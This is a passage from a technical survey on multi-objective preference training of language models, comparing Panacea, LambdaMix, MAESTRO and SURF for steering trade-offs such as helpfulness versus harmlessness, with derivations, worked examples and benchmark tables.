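The columns of U and V define the trainable directions. The first k have learned strengths σ that don't depend on the user's preferences, and the other M correspond to the objectives. Zhong and colleagues found that the σ values were usually between 0.00001 and 0.01, so an unscaled preference weight of 0.5 would be at least 50 times larger. A learned factor s, separate for each matrix, scales the preference weights to correct this.

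At every training iteration, Panacea draws one set of weights, inserts it into all the matrices, and updates U, V, σ and s to improve the weighted objective. The objective can be a reward, a DPO loss or the likelihood of example answers. Zhong and colleagues report that Panacea's fronts are convex, evenly spread and better than those of rewarded soups, with no sign of saturation at ten objectives.

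Two later reimplementations did much worse. On BeaverTails, with harmlessness and helpfulness as the objectives, Lee and colleagues measured a hypervolume of 7.7 for Panacea, compared with 8.8 for rewarded soups and 10.6 for their own conditioned policy. Karouzos and Aletras, who used a different scale, measured 0.691 for Panacea on the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.685 for the untrained model. Their version started σ and s at zero and had only 500 small updates to grow them, which may explain why it changed so little. Both papers propose competing methods, so these results are better evidence that Panacea is hard to transfer to a new setup than that it doesn't work.

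### LambdaMix: mixing adapters without Dirichlet draws

LambdaMix, which Karouzos and Aletras introduced in November 2026, gives each objective its own adapter and uses

W = W₀ + (a/r)(w₁B₁A₁ + … + w_M B_M A_M)

B_m and A_m are the two small matrices that form objective m's adapter, r is their inner dimension (8 here) and a is a constant (128). A fixed schedule of widening weights replaces the Dirichlet draws. Each training step mixes the adapters according to the current weights, samples eight answers per prompt, and standardises each reward within the eight. It then sums the standardised rewards using the same weights and updates the adapters with GRPO. Every adapter with a non-zero weight is trained on the combined reward, so the harmlessness adapter also learns to work in a mixture, unlike an expert trained for harmlessness alone.

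The table gives the helpfulness and harmlessness results for Qwen3.5-9B. The last three rows show control versions of LambdaMix that Karouzos and Aletras tested at the same eleven mixtures.

| Training | Hypervolume | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span |
|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | 0.8735 | 1.931 | 1.982 |
| Weights in the prompt | 0.7760 | 0.300 | 0.379 |
| Only the adapter mixture varies | 0.8144 | 0.116 | 0.108 |
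| Only the reward weights vary | 0.7960 | 0.138 | 0.175 |
| Neither varies | 0.8203 | 0.117 | 0.169 |

The control versions have narrow spans, as the averaged objective predicts. If only the mixture varies, every mixture is trained towards equal weights, so there is no reason for them to behave differently. If only the reward weights vary, the policy that writes the answers stays the same, and training optimises the reward under the mean weights, as it does for a model that ignores its input. All three versions are therefore trained towards roughly the same even balance. A wide front requires the weights to change both the policy and its reward together.

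The pattern was the same on maths problems with formatting rules. On this model, LambdaMix's accuracy span was 0.287, compared with 0.050 when only the mixture varied and 0.017 when only the reward weights varied. On the larger 27-billion-parameter model, moving all the weight from formatting to accuracy raised accuracy from 47% to 95% and lowered compliance with the formatting rules from 98% to 75%.

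LambdaMix beats prompt conditioning by 0.098 in hypervolume, but the version in which neither weight varies also beats prompt conditioning by 0.044, or 45% of that lead. Something unrelated to learning different trade-offs must account for that part, such as having two adapters or their initial values.

Prompt conditioning may also have been at a disadvantage. Karouzos and Aletras identified the objectives in the prompt only by labels such as "pku_helpfulness". Lee and colleagues also described each objective, and found that removing the descriptions reduced coverage at the extremes. They used a learning rate ten times higher and adapters with an inner dimension of 64 instead of 8. Their prompt-conditioned policy matched or beat policies trained separately for each weighting, so putting weights in a prompt does not always produce the narrow span shown in the table.

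A method that routes between separately trained adapters did better than LambdaMix in some tests. On Olmo 3 7B, it had a higher hypervolume for helpfulness and harmlessness (0.784 against 0.763) and on the maths task (0.558 against 0.529), but it needed three training stages and 96,000 sampled answers, three times as many as LambdaMix.

Karouzos and Aletras also trained LambdaMix without standardising each reward separately. These are the hypervolumes with and without that step:

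| Task | Model | With | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | Olmo 3 7B | 0.763 | 0.703 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 0.791 | 0.768 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.874 | 0.848 |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.855 | 0.827 |
| Maths with formatting rules | Olmo 3 7B | 0.529 | 0.514 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 0.656 | 0.737 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.810 | 0.759 |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.890 | 0.898 |
| Rewriting comments for privacy | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.386 | 0.438 |
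| | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.446 | 0.455 |

Standardising helped in all four cases with learned reward models, whose scores have no natural scale. On the other two tasks, where both rewards already run from 0 to 1, it helped in only two of six cases. Karouzos and Aletras suggest that standardising gives too much influence to small differences on an objective where the sampled answers are nearly tied.

Whether LambdaMix standardises affects how it ranks against other methods. On the rewriting task with the 9-billion-parameter model, LambdaMix without standardising had the highest hypervolume of any method, but the standard version, which does standardise, scored below both the routing method (0.429) and simple averaging of two experts' adapters (0.419). Someone applying LambdaMix to a new task would have to choose between the two versions on validation data, before seeing the test results.

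## Choosing the concentration, or letting training choose it

In practice, the concentration changes the front a lot, and a value that produces a good front for one pair of objectives can produce a very poor one for another. Any Dirichlet distribution would work if a single model could be optimal at every choice of preference weights and training always found that model. Developers can try several values and keep the best, or let training adjust the Dirichlet parameters.

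### What changing the concentration does

Gupta and colleagues varied the concentration for MO-ODPO, their prompt-conditioned version of online DPO. On Anthropic-HH, models trained with low values could write helpful answers or harmless ones but could not balance the two, and higher values made the model more steerable. On TL;DR the effect reversed, and high values left the model near a single trade-off whatever weights it received. The best values were 1.0 for Anthropic-HH and 0.7 for TL;DR, both for MO-ODPO and for the reinforcement-learning policy they compared it with. These settings are fairly similar, since about 30% of draws from Dir(0.7, 0.7) give one objective more than 90% of the weight, compared with 20% of draws from the uniform Dir(1, 1).

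Lee and colleagues found a similar reversal in October 2026 when they trained a prompt-conditioned policy with PPO on HH-RLHF, using Dir(0.5, 0.5), Dir(1, 1) and Dir(5, 5). Dir(5, 5) was the best of the three for harmlessness against helpfulness but the worst for humour against helpfulness.

| Objectives | Training | Low concentration | High concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | MO-ODPO | Two kinds of answer, no balance | More steerable |
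| Summary quality and factual consistency | MO-ODPO | More steerable | Close to one point |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | PPO | Worse than Dir(5, 5) | Best of three |
| Humour and helpfulness | PPO | Recovers the front | Collapses the front |

The three-answer example showed both failures. The low-concentration failure resembles the switch, which gives either a full answer or a refusal, because few draws from Dir(0.5, 0.5) fall near equal weights and the model is rarely trained to compromise. The high-concentration failure resembles the model that ignores its weights, because when nearly all the draws are close to equal weights, one answer can suit almost all of them.

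Which failure occurs may depend on how strongly the objectives conflict. Suppose the guarded answer B scored 0.8 on both objectives instead of 0.4. B would then have the highest weighted sum whenever the helpfulness weight was between 0.2 and 0.8. That range covers 96% of draws from Dir(5, 5), so a model that always gave B would lose almost nothing by ignoring its weights. It covers only 41% of draws from Dir(0.5, 0.5), so training would favour learning the other two answers much more strongly. With B at its original 0.4, the best answer changes from C to A exactly at equal weights, so even draws near the centre have different best answers.

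The measurements fit this explanation loosely. On HH-RLHF, the harmlessness and helpfulness reward models ranked 26% of answer pairs the same way, and the humour and helpfulness models 38%. High concentration helped with harmlessness and helpfulness, which conflict more by this measure, and hurt with humour and helpfulness. But two pairs of objectives are not much evidence, and Lee and colleagues at one point call humour and helpfulness the more conflicting pair, which contradicts their own agreement figures.

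Outside language models, *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) tested different concentrations on two datasets with strongly conflicting objectives and two with weakly conflicting ones. Raising the concentration moved the extreme solutions toward the middle of the front, even where the hypervolume stayed stable. The concentration mattered most where the conflict was strong, and more for the weighted sum than for Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. The paper's explanation is that low concentrations make the draws more variable, which pushes the network to learn features that the objectives share. Dimitriadis and colleagues, by contrast, saw large jumps between consecutive draws as a source of instability.

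The Conditional Language Policy paper may also support high concentrations. Lee and colleagues report that it found prompt-conditioned policies to be particularly sensitive to the sampling distribution, and more steerable when that distribution was narrower. If "narrower" means closer to the centre, this agrees with the two results for helpfulness and harmlessness but not with those for summaries or humour. The paper sampled weights uniformly for its own method.

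Anyone tuning the concentration should therefore check the ends and the middle of the front separately, as well as hypervolume. Changing the concentration won't fix every collapse, as the failed reproduction of MO-ODPO by Lee and colleagues showed.

### How an average can neglect some weights

As the previous section showed, training on an average can favour a change that helps most draws but hurts a rare region of weights. Lee and colleagues explain the sensitivity to concentration with the case where the gain and the loss are equal. Suppose a draw lands in the small region with probability ε, and one policy already does worst there. A second policy scores Δ less in that region and Δ more everywhere else. The second policy's average return is higher by

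(1 − ε)Δ − εΔ = (1 − 2ε)Δ

and its lowest return is lower by Δ. The change in the average is positive whenever ε is below one half.

For example, let ε and Δ both be 0.1, with returns of 0.8 and 0.5 for the first policy:

| Policy | Return in the large region | Return in the small region | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| Second | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.85 |

The average rises by 0.08, which is 0.8 of the gain in the large region, while the worst return falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

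The concentration determines which preference weights are rarely sampled. Moving from Dir(0.5, 0.5) to Dir(5, 5) makes draws near the corners much rarer and draws near equal weights more common. Both regions have a probability below one half under either setting, so changing the concentration only changes how much poor performance in each region affects the training objective.

The lemma assumes that the two policies exist, but it doesn't show that a real model has to trade one region off against the other. A model with enough capacity might gain in the large region without losing in the small one. The collapsed fronts are consistent with such a tradeoff, but they could also come from weak incentives to use the weights or from training that stopped too early.

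### The max-min objective

Lee and colleagues respond by changing the distribution while the model trains. Their method, MAESTRO, produced the prompt-conditioned policy that earlier sections compared with soups and per-weight policies. Its objective is

max_θ min_α E_{w ∼ Dir(α)} [ J_w(π_θ(· | w)) ]

Training adjusts the model's parameters θ to maximise the average scalarised return and the Dirichlet parameters α to minimise it. Updating α shifts the draws towards weights where the current model scores badly, so the model trains on more of those weights. Lee and colleagues call the minimising side the adversary.

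An adversary that could choose any distribution would put every draw on the worst setting of the weights, because an average can't be lower than its lowest term. The model would then train on one setting at a time, and the draws would jump whenever a different setting became the worst. A Dirichlet distribution with limited concentration spreads its draws over nearby settings and can shift gradually.

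The Dirichlet family also restricts what the adversary can target. A Dirichlet distribution can favour both corners at once, or one area in the interior, but not two separate interior areas. If a model did badly near (0.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.25) but well at (0.5, 0.5), a Dirichlet distribution could cover both weak areas only by also covering the centre or the corners. The mixtures that Ye and colleagues use would not have this problem.

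### One round of MAESTRO

Training starts from uniform draws, with every Dirichlet parameter at 1. Each round then has four steps:

1. **Test the current model.** Draw weights for 8 prompts from Dir(α), let the model answer, and score each answer on every objective.
2. **Compute the feedback.** Convert the scores to a common scale by comparing the 8 answers, then take the weighted sum for each.
3. **Update α.** Make draws with low feedback more likely.
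4. **Train the model.** Draw weights for 64 new prompts from the updated distribution and take a PPO step on the answers.

The adversary adds one generated answer for every eight that the model trains on. In the PPO step, the model estimates a separate advantage for each objective, then combines the advantages using the weights in the prompt.

Step 3 needs the gradient of an average with respect to the distribution that produced it. MAESTRO uses the score-function identity, which is also the basis of many reinforcement-learning algorithms:

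gradient of E[J_w] = E[ (J_w − b) × gradient of log p_α(w) ]

Here p_α is the Dirichlet density and b is a baseline, for which MAESTRO uses the average feedback in the batch. Subtracting a baseline reduces the noise. For one Dirichlet parameter,

∂ log p_α(w) / ∂α_m = ln w_m − ψ(α_m) + ψ(A)

where A is the sum of the parameters and ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of ln Γ. The average of ln w_m under the Dirichlet distribution is ψ(α_m) − ψ(A), so the expression measures how far ln w_m lies above its own average. Multiplying it by each draw's feedback minus the baseline, and averaging over the 8 draws, gives an estimated gradient g_m. The update is then

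α_m ← α_m × exp(−η g_m)

with a step size η of 0.1 for two objectives and 0.3 for three.

From Dir(1, 1), ψ(1) − ψ(2) is −1, so the expression becomes ln w_m + 1. Suppose a draw of (0.9, 0.1) has feedback 0.2 below the baseline, and treat it as the whole batch. Then

g₁ = −0.2 × (ln 0.9 + 1) = −0.179, so α₁ becomes exp(0.0179) = 1.018

g₂ = −0.2 × (ln 0.1 + 1) = 0.261, so α₂ becomes exp(−0.0261) = 0.974

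The mean of the first weight rises from 0.5 to 0.511, so the next round will test and train on slightly more weights like (0.9, 0.1). Other draws with the same feedback have different effects:

| Draw, 0.2 below the baseline | New α₁ | New α₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.006 | 1.006 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 1.018 | 0.974 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | 1.020 | 0.930 |

Poor feedback at equal weights raises both parameters and concentrates the draws near the centre. Good feedback there lowers both parameters and spreads the draws out. For example, a draw scoring 0.2 above the baseline would lower both to 0.994. In a real batch, each draw has only an eighth of these effects.

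Multiplying instead of adding keeps the parameters positive, as a Dirichlet distribution requires. It also makes each step proportional, so a step that raises a parameter from 0.5 to 0.55 would raise another from 5 to 5.5.

### Why the parameters need limits

MAESTRO keeps every Dirichlet parameter between 0.001 and 100. The lower limit controls noise. When a parameter is small, some draws give that objective almost no weight, and the logarithm of a tiny weight is a large negative number. The standard deviation of the expression in the gradient is 1 under Dir(1, 1) but about 866 under Dir(0.001, 0.001). The limit keeps the standard deviation finite, but a run whose parameters got close to 0.001 would still have very erratic updates.

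The upper limit determines how closely the Dirichlet distribution can focus on the worst weights. Let L be the most that the scalarised return can change per unit of total change in the weights. Lee and colleagues prove that the lowest average the adversary can reach exceeds the lowest single return by at most

L × ( √(M / (α_max + 1)) + 2M α_min / α_max )

With two objectives and MAESTRO's limits, this bound is about 0.14L. In the three-answer example, moving 0.1 of weight from one objective to the other changes the two weights by 0.2 in total and the best return by at most 0.1, so L is 0.5 and the bound is 0.07. The actual difference is 0.028, because a model that responds perfectly to its weights has its lowest return, 0.5, at equal weights and averages 0.528 under Dir(100, 100).

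### Comparing answers within the batch

Raw rewards would be poor feedback for the adversary. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, yet adding 5 to every harmlessness score would raise the scalarised return by 5 times the harmlessness weight. Settings that favour helpfulness would then look worst served, even though no answer had changed. A reward with a wider range would also dominate the updates.

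MAESTRO instead compares each answer j with the other answers in the batch, one objective at a time:

r̃_j = average over the other answers k of σ(τ(r_j − r_k))

As before, σ(z) is 1/(1 + exp(−z)). When τ is large, r̃_j is the fraction of the other answers that answer j beats, so only the ranking counts. Lee and colleagues use τ = 1, which keeps some information about the size of the differences. With only two answers, a lead of 1 point gives 0.73 and 0.27, and a lead of 10 points gives almost exactly 1 and 0. A tenfold difference in the lead therefore becomes a roughly twofold difference in the gap between the transformed scores. The policy itself trains on the raw weighted sum, so reward scales still affect what each choice of weights means.

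The comparison also prevents the adversary from helping a model that ignores its weights. Such a model's answers all come from the same distribution, so the expected value of r̃ is 0.5 for every objective at every setting. Because the weights sum to 1, the expected feedback is also 0.5 at every setting, and α changes only through noise.

### Results against other methods

Lee and colleagues trained every method on LLaMA-2-7B with the same small added matrices and the same data, and repeated each run with five random seeds. They tested rewarded soups, Rewards-in-Context, their version of Panacea, and Bone Soups. Like rewarded soups, Bone Soups merges separately trained experts, but it trains each expert on an uneven mixture of the rewards (here 70% and 30%) instead of a single reward.

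The table gives the average for MAESTRO, followed by the best average among the other four methods. Harmlessness, helpfulness and humour use BeaverTails, and the summaries use TL;DR.

| Measure | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Humour and helpfulness | Summary quality and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 10.59 / 9.48 | 8.87 / 6.98 | 1.478 / 1.470 |
| Average scalarised return | 1.320 / 1.124 | 1.505 / 1.232 | 0.604 / 0.670 |
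| Worst-served return | 0.760 / 0.407 | 1.084 / 0.665 | −0.282 / −0.184 |
| Best-to-worst gap (lower is better) | 1.161 / 1.245 | 1.110 / 1.347 | 2.153 / 1.324 |

On BeaverTails, MAESTRO leads on every measure, and by more than random variation would explain. For harmlessness and helpfulness, its hypervolume is 1.1 higher than that of the runner-up, Bone Soups, while the standard deviations across seeds are 0.22 for MAESTRO and 0.11 for Bone Soups. The worst-served return nearly doubled, though that ratio depends on the reward models' arbitrary zero points.

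The comparison with Bone Soups has some weaknesses. Lee and colleagues left out the final extrapolation step of Bone Soups because the released code tunes it on validation data that overlaps with the training data. They also found that the Bone Soups front collapsed for some mixtures, including the 60–40 mixture that its original paper recommends, so its results depend on choosing a good mixture. But when they repeated the comparison at three learning rates, MAESTRO had the better front at each.

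### How much of the lead comes from the adversary

The direct test of what the adversary adds is to compare MAESTRO with the same training under the three fixed concentrations, since the other methods differ from it in much more than the sampling distribution. For harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO's front was about as wide as that of Dir(5, 5), with better trade-offs along it. For humour and helpfulness, where none of the fixed distributions did well along the whole front, MAESTRO's front was considerably better.

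Lee and colleagues report this test only as plotted fronts on HH-RLHF, without hypervolumes. The harmlessness reward model for that dataset favours needless refusals, so some of the apparent improvement in harmlessness and helpfulness may not be real. The three concentrations tested leave a large gap between 1 and 5, and each gives every objective the same parameter. The test supports the claim that MAESTRO removes the need to search over concentrations, a useful saving when one run takes about 9 GPU hours and three would take about 27. It is weaker evidence that MAESTRO beats a well-tuned fixed distribution.

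Changing the adversary's feedback made little difference. When Lee and colleagues replaced the batch comparison with a rescaling of each reward by its range, the fronts stayed close. Values of τ from 0.5 to 5 gave similar fronts for harmlessness and helpfulness, and did not rank consistently for the other two pairs. The method may be robust to these choices, or the exact direction of the updates may not matter much.

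The path of α during training would help distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't plot it. Lee and colleagues say the adversary concentrates on interior weights because the scalarised returns at the corners are far above those near the centre. That would make the draws more like Dir(5, 5), which was the best fixed choice for harmlessness and helpfulness. But Dir(5, 5) was the worst for humour and helpfulness, where MAESTRO did well. Either α moved differently on that pair, or moving gradually away from uniform draws avoids the collapse that starting at Dir(5, 5) causes.

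A control could test this by replaying MAESTRO's sequence of α values in a new run without the feedback. Karouzos and Aletras move their weights in the opposite direction, from the centre outwards, on a schedule fixed before training. Their controls test whether the adapter mixture and the reward weights need to vary, but not whether the schedule helps, so it is still unclear which direction is better or whether the order matters.

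### Low returns are not always a sign of poor training

The max-min objective directs training towards weights with low returns, which are not necessarily the weights where the model could improve most. A fixed policy's scalarised return is linear in the weights, so the best achievable return, which is the maximum over policies, is convex. With comparable rewards, it is typically high at the corners and low somewhere in between. In the three-answer example, even a model that responds perfectly therefore has its lowest return at equal weights, where it cannot improve.

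The shortfall from per-weight policies would be a better target, but training those policies first would defeat the purpose of training one model.

The batch comparison doesn't remove the problem. When the rewards in a batch are close together, the feedback is roughly a constant plus a multiple of w · (r − r̄), where r̄ is the batch average. Suppose the draws have gathered around some weights w₀, so that r̄ is close to J(w₀). If the policy is optimal for every w, then w · J(w) is at least w · J(w₀), so no other weights can have lower feedback than w₀. The draws would therefore tend to stay where they are. The feedback can direct training to weights that need it only where the policy falls short of its optimum.

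The max-min objective also gives little incentive to steer, because the coin toss already has the highest possible worst-served return in the three-answer example. If α reached its upper limit, a perfectly steered model would average only 0.028 more than the coin toss. Steering has to come from the PPO step, which rewards each answer according to the weights in its prompt, and from draws spread widely enough for those weights to matter.

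MAESTRO's small steps probably prevent the draws from narrowing that far. At Dir(1, 1), the exact gradient for a perfectly steered model in this example is −0.048 for each parameter, so one update raises both to only 1.005. An estimate from 8 draws has a standard error of about 0.07, which is larger than the gradient's magnitude, though much of this noise averages out over many updates. One pass through BeaverTails takes about 470 updates. If there were no noise and the feedback were the returns themselves, these would raise both parameters from 1 to about 3, so the upper limit of 100 would have no effect.

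### What the theory covers

Lee and colleagues prove that their objective is sound if one conditioned policy can come within ε of the best scalarised return at every w. No other model can then beat that policy by more than ε at any w. The same bound holds when returns are averaged over a Dirichlet distribution, and therefore also for the worst-case average. When all weights are positive, the policy is approximately a supported point of the front.

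However, the assumption removes most of the need for an adversary, because any fixed distribution would then work as well. The adversary is supposed to help when a single model can't serve every setting equally well, but the theorem guarantees little in that case. The converse also fails, because a policy can be optimal in the worst case without being Pareto-optimal at every setting.

The update in step 3 is not an exact gradient of the objective either. Each answer's feedback depends on the other seven answers, whose weights also come from Dir(α). Changing α would change those answers too, but the update treats them as fixed. Lee and colleagues therefore call the update a heuristic and rely on experiments to show that it works. Because the policy still trains on a weighted sum, a better distribution of weights can't make the policy reach unsupported points (see "Why a weighted sum can miss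 parts of the front").

### Objectives that barely conflict

MAESTRO's results are much weaker for summaries. Its hypervolume was only 0.008 above Bone Soups's, with a standard deviation of 0.11. It came third of the five methods on average scalarised return and fourth on worst-served return, the measure closest to what its objective is meant to improve.

Lee and colleagues attribute this to the weak conflict between the two reward models. Their scores are nearly unrelated, with a rank correlation of −0.19, compared with −0.66 for harmlessness and helpfulness on BeaverTails. With unrelated scores, about one answer in a hundred should be in the top tenth on both, so a model can learn to write such answers whatever the weights are. When the scores strongly oppose each other, such answers are much rarer, and different weights favour different answers.

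A second summary-quality model conflicted just as little with faithfulness. Using it gave the collapsed front mentioned earlier, where even per-weight policies barely spread out, so there was little trade-off to recover with any sampling distribution.

Weak conflict doesn't explain everything, though, because Bone Soups used the same two reward models and still had a better worst-served return than MAESTRO (−0.184 against −0.282, a difference of more than three of MAESTRO's standard deviations). Gupta and colleagues obtained a well-spread front on TL;DR with different reward models, whose scores they describe as anti-correlated. One gives higher scores to comprehensive summaries and the other to concise ones. The amount of conflict therefore depends on both the pair of reward models and the task. Developers can measure it before training by scoring a sample of the starting model's answers,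 which takes far less compute than searching over concentrations.

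## Why evenly spread weights give unevenly spread trade-offs

Draws from Dir(1, 1) spread preference weights evenly over the simplex, but the returns of the policies at those weights can still bunch together on the Pareto front. This happens because the same change in the weights moves the returns much further in some parts of the simplex than in others.

Lee and colleagues credit this observation to Das and Dennis (1997), in *A closer look at drawbacks of minimizing weighted sums of objectives*. A year later, Das and Dennis published normal-boundary intersection, an alternative that doesn't use weights. It marks evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two single-objective optima, then moves outwards from each point at right angles to the line until it reaches the edge of what is achievable. They proved that evenly spaced starting points give evenly spread results regardless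 of the objectives' scales. However, de Weck and Willcox warn in MIT lecture notes that the results may not be Pareto-optimal where the edge curves inwards, so they need filtering. Each point also requires solving a constrained problem, whereas RLHF is set up to maximise a single reward. The other option is to keep the weighted sum and choose the weights more carefully.

### Speed along the front

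With two objectives, let w be the weight on helpfulness, so that harmlessness gets 1 − w. Let F₁(w) and F₂(w) be the returns of the best policy for those weights. As w goes from 0 to 1, the point (F₁, F₂) travels along the front from the harmless end to the helpful end. Jiang and colleagues, who developed SURF, describe its journey with three quantities:

- **Traversal speed**, v(w) = √(F₁′(w)² + F₂′(w)²), is the distance the point moves per unit change in w. At a speed of 2, raising w by 0.01 moves the point by about 0.02.
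- **Arc length**, s(w), is the distance travelled so far, which is the integral of v from 0 to w.
- **Normalised arc length**, Φ(w) = s(w)/s(1), is the fraction of the front covered so far. It rises from 0 to 1.

Suppose a developer draws w from a distribution with density p(w). The draws between w and w + dw make up a share p(w) dw of the total, and their points land on a stretch of the front of length v(w) dw. The density of points per unit of length is therefore

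p(w) / v(w)

Uniform draws have p(w) = 1, so their points have density 1/v(w) and are sparse where the point moves fast and crowded where it moves slowly. They are evenly spread only if the speed is constant. To spread the points evenly, the developer has to draw weights with density v(w)/s(1), which samples the fast regions more heavily. For a fixed number of evenly spaced points, the developer picks the weights at which Φ reaches 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1.

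### The speed for a single prompt

For a single prompt with a KL penalty, the speed has an exact formula. The optimal policy is the tilted reference model, with probabilities proportional to π_ref(y) exp((w r₁(y) + (1 − w) r₂(y))/β). Let D(y) = r₁(y) − r₂(y), the amount by which an answer's helpfulness score exceeds its harmlessness score. Raising w slightly makes answers with a high D more likely and those with a low D less likely. Differentiating the policy shows that the gap between the two returns grows at the rate

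d(J₁ − J₂)/dw = Var(D)/β

where the variance is over answers from the current policy.

To split this rate between the two objectives, count each return minus the KL penalty, as Jiang and colleagues do. F₁ and F₂ are then these penalised returns, and the penalty cancels when one is subtracted from the other, so F₁′ − F₂′ is also Var(D)/β. The policy already maximises wF₁ + (1 − w)F₂, so a tiny change in the policy leaves that sum unchanged, which means that wF₁′ + (1 − w)F₂′ = 0. Solving the two equations gives

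F₁′ = (1 − w) Var(D)/β and F₂′ = −w Var(D)/β

and therefore

v(w) = √(w² + (1 − w)²) × Var(D)/β

The square root only varies between 0.71 at equal weights and 1 at the corners, so the variance usually matters more. If the policy splits its probability between a very helpful answer and a very harmless one, D varies a lot and a small change in the weights shifts a lot of probability. Once the policy puts almost all its probability on one answer, D hardly varies and changing the weights has very little effect.

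In the three-answer example, D is 1 for the full answer A, 0 for the guarded answer B and −1 for the refusal C. At β = 0.25 and equal weights, the probabilities are 0.3745, 0.2510 and 0.3745. The mean of D is zero and its variance is 0.749, so

v(0.5) = 0.707 × 0.749 / 0.25 ≈ 2.12

At the helpful corner, the probabilities are 0.902, 0.082 and 0.017, the variance is 0.135 and the speed is 0.54. The front is symmetric, so the other corner has the same speed. With uniform draws, points are about four times as dense at the ends of the front as in the middle. If a developer tests weights in steps of 0.2, the five steps cover 12%, 23%, 30%, 23% and 12% of the front.

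Leaving out the penalty, as the usual plots do, makes the crowding worse in this example. The speed at equal weights is still 2.12, but the speed at a corner falls to 0.38.

No symmetric Dirichlet distribution corrects this exactly. An even spread requires a density of 1.55 at equal weights and 0.39 at the corners, but a symmetric Dirichlet density at the corners is always zero, one or infinite. Dir(2, 2) comes fairly close, with a density of 1.5 at equal weights, but it puts only 2.8% of its draws below w = 0.1, and an even spread requires 4.8%.

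### What a smaller β does

Lowering the KL penalty β has two opposing effects on the speed. Dividing by a smaller β raises the speed everywhere, but the policy also becomes more certain of its answer at most weights, which lowers the variance and therefore the speed. In the three-answer example, the first effect is larger at equal weights, where A and C are tied, and the second is larger at the corners.

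| β | Speed at equal weights | Speed at a corner | Share of the front covered by w from 0.4 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 18% |
| 0.25 | 2.12 | 0.54 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 5.97 | 0.026 | 67% |
| 0.05 | 13.2 | 0.0001 | 95% |

With a strong penalty, the speed along the front is nearly constant and evenly spaced weights work well, but the front is less than half as long as at β = 0.25. At β = 0.05, a fifth of the weights covers almost the entire front, and the rest produce near-copies of the two end policies. Testing more weights close to 0.5 could still find intermediate policies.

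The fast region can lie away from the middle, depending on how the rewards are scaled. Multiplying the helpfulness reward by ten moves the tie between A and C, and the fast region with it, to w = 1/11. A developer who doesn't know how the reward scales compare can't tell in advance where to put the extra weights.

Real training uses many prompts. If the model is flexible enough to find the best policy for each prompt separately, the formula still holds, with Var(D) averaged over the prompts. Averaging tends to even out the speed because different prompts have their ties at different weights. But if most prompts in a dataset switch from answering to refusing at about the same weights, the trade-off will still change quickly over a narrow range of weights.

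### How SURF moves the weights

Outside simple cases like this one, nobody knows Φ before training, and measuring it requires the very policies that the weights are meant to produce. SURF, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in May 2026, alternates between the two. It starts with evenly spaced weights and a separate policy for each, then repeats four steps:

1. **Solve at the current weights.** Train each policy a little further on its weighted sum, starting from where it stopped in the previous round.
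2. **Measure the gaps.** Compute the straight-line distance between each pair of neighbouring points, and add the distances up from one end to estimate the arc length at each weight.
3. **Rebuild the curve.** Fit a smooth, always-increasing curve through these estimates and divide it by the total length, which gives an estimate of Φ. To avoid sudden jumps, blend it with the previous estimate. Jiang and colleagues give the new curve 30% of the say.
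4. **Move the weights.** Find the weights at which the blended curve reaches 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1, and use them in the next round.

One round of correction on the three-answer example, at β = 0.25 with six weights and exact solutions, starts from weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The gaps between their points are 0.16, 0.31, 0.41, 0.31 and 0.16, so the estimated arc length reaches 12% of the total at w = 0.2, 35% at w = 0.4, 65% at w = 0.6 and 88% at w = 0.8. Linear interpolation at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% gives new weights of 0.27, 0.43, 0.57 and 0.73. The five steps between the new points cover 19%, 21%, 20%, 21% and 19% of the front. The exact weights are 0.28, 0.43, 0.57 and 0.72, so one full correction comes within about 0.01 of them. With the 30% blend, the first round would only move the weights to 0.22, 0.41, 0.59 and 0.78.

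SURF doesn't change how each policy is trained, so it works with PPO or any other algorithm that can maximise a weighted reward. Someone who wants an uneven spread, such as one with more points near the helpful end, can replace the even fractions in step 4 with their own.

Step 2 is sensitive to noise because random errors make measured gaps longer on average. If each measured return has a standard error of 0.02, two identical policies will appear to be about 0.035 apart on average. Where the front moves slowly, much of the apparent movement may be noise, and SURF would then put too many weights there. For language models, Jiang and colleagues reduce the problem by averaging each policy's rewards over successive training batches.

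A conditioned policy could use the same idea with less compute. After training, a developer could sweep the weights, measure the gaps between the resulting trade-offs and request new weights where the gaps are large, which only requires generating more test answers. Jiang and colleagues trained separate policies, so their results don't show how well this works, or whether a conditioned policy would improve if more of its training weights came from regions where the trade-offs change quickly.

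### What the convergence result assumes

Jiang and colleagues prove that SURF's estimate of Φ improves until it reaches a limit set by the number of points. The proof needs three assumptions:

- There is a way to redescribe the policies under which every objective, written as a loss, is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with curvature that never vanishes). Each choice of weights then has exactly one best policy, and sweeping the weights reaches the whole front.
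- The constraints on the policies are well behaved, and the same ones are binding at every weight.
- The two objectives always pull in different directions, so the speed never falls to zero.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty meets the first two assumptions if the policy can be any probability distribution over actions and visits every state often enough. The redescription represents the policy by how often it takes each action in each state. The third assumption usually holds unless the objectives coincide. A language model with a fixed number of trainable parameters can't represent every distribution over answers, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the experiment on language models.

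Under these assumptions, the combined error in the curve and the policies shrinks by a fixed proportion each round, down to a floor proportional to 1/N², so doubling the number of gaps cuts the floor to a quarter. The result also requires enough points given how uneven the front is, and enough training in each round. With the 30% blend, the guaranteed reduction is 7.5% per round, so seven rounds are certain to remove only about 42% of the initial error. This is a worst case, and the three-answer example improves faster.

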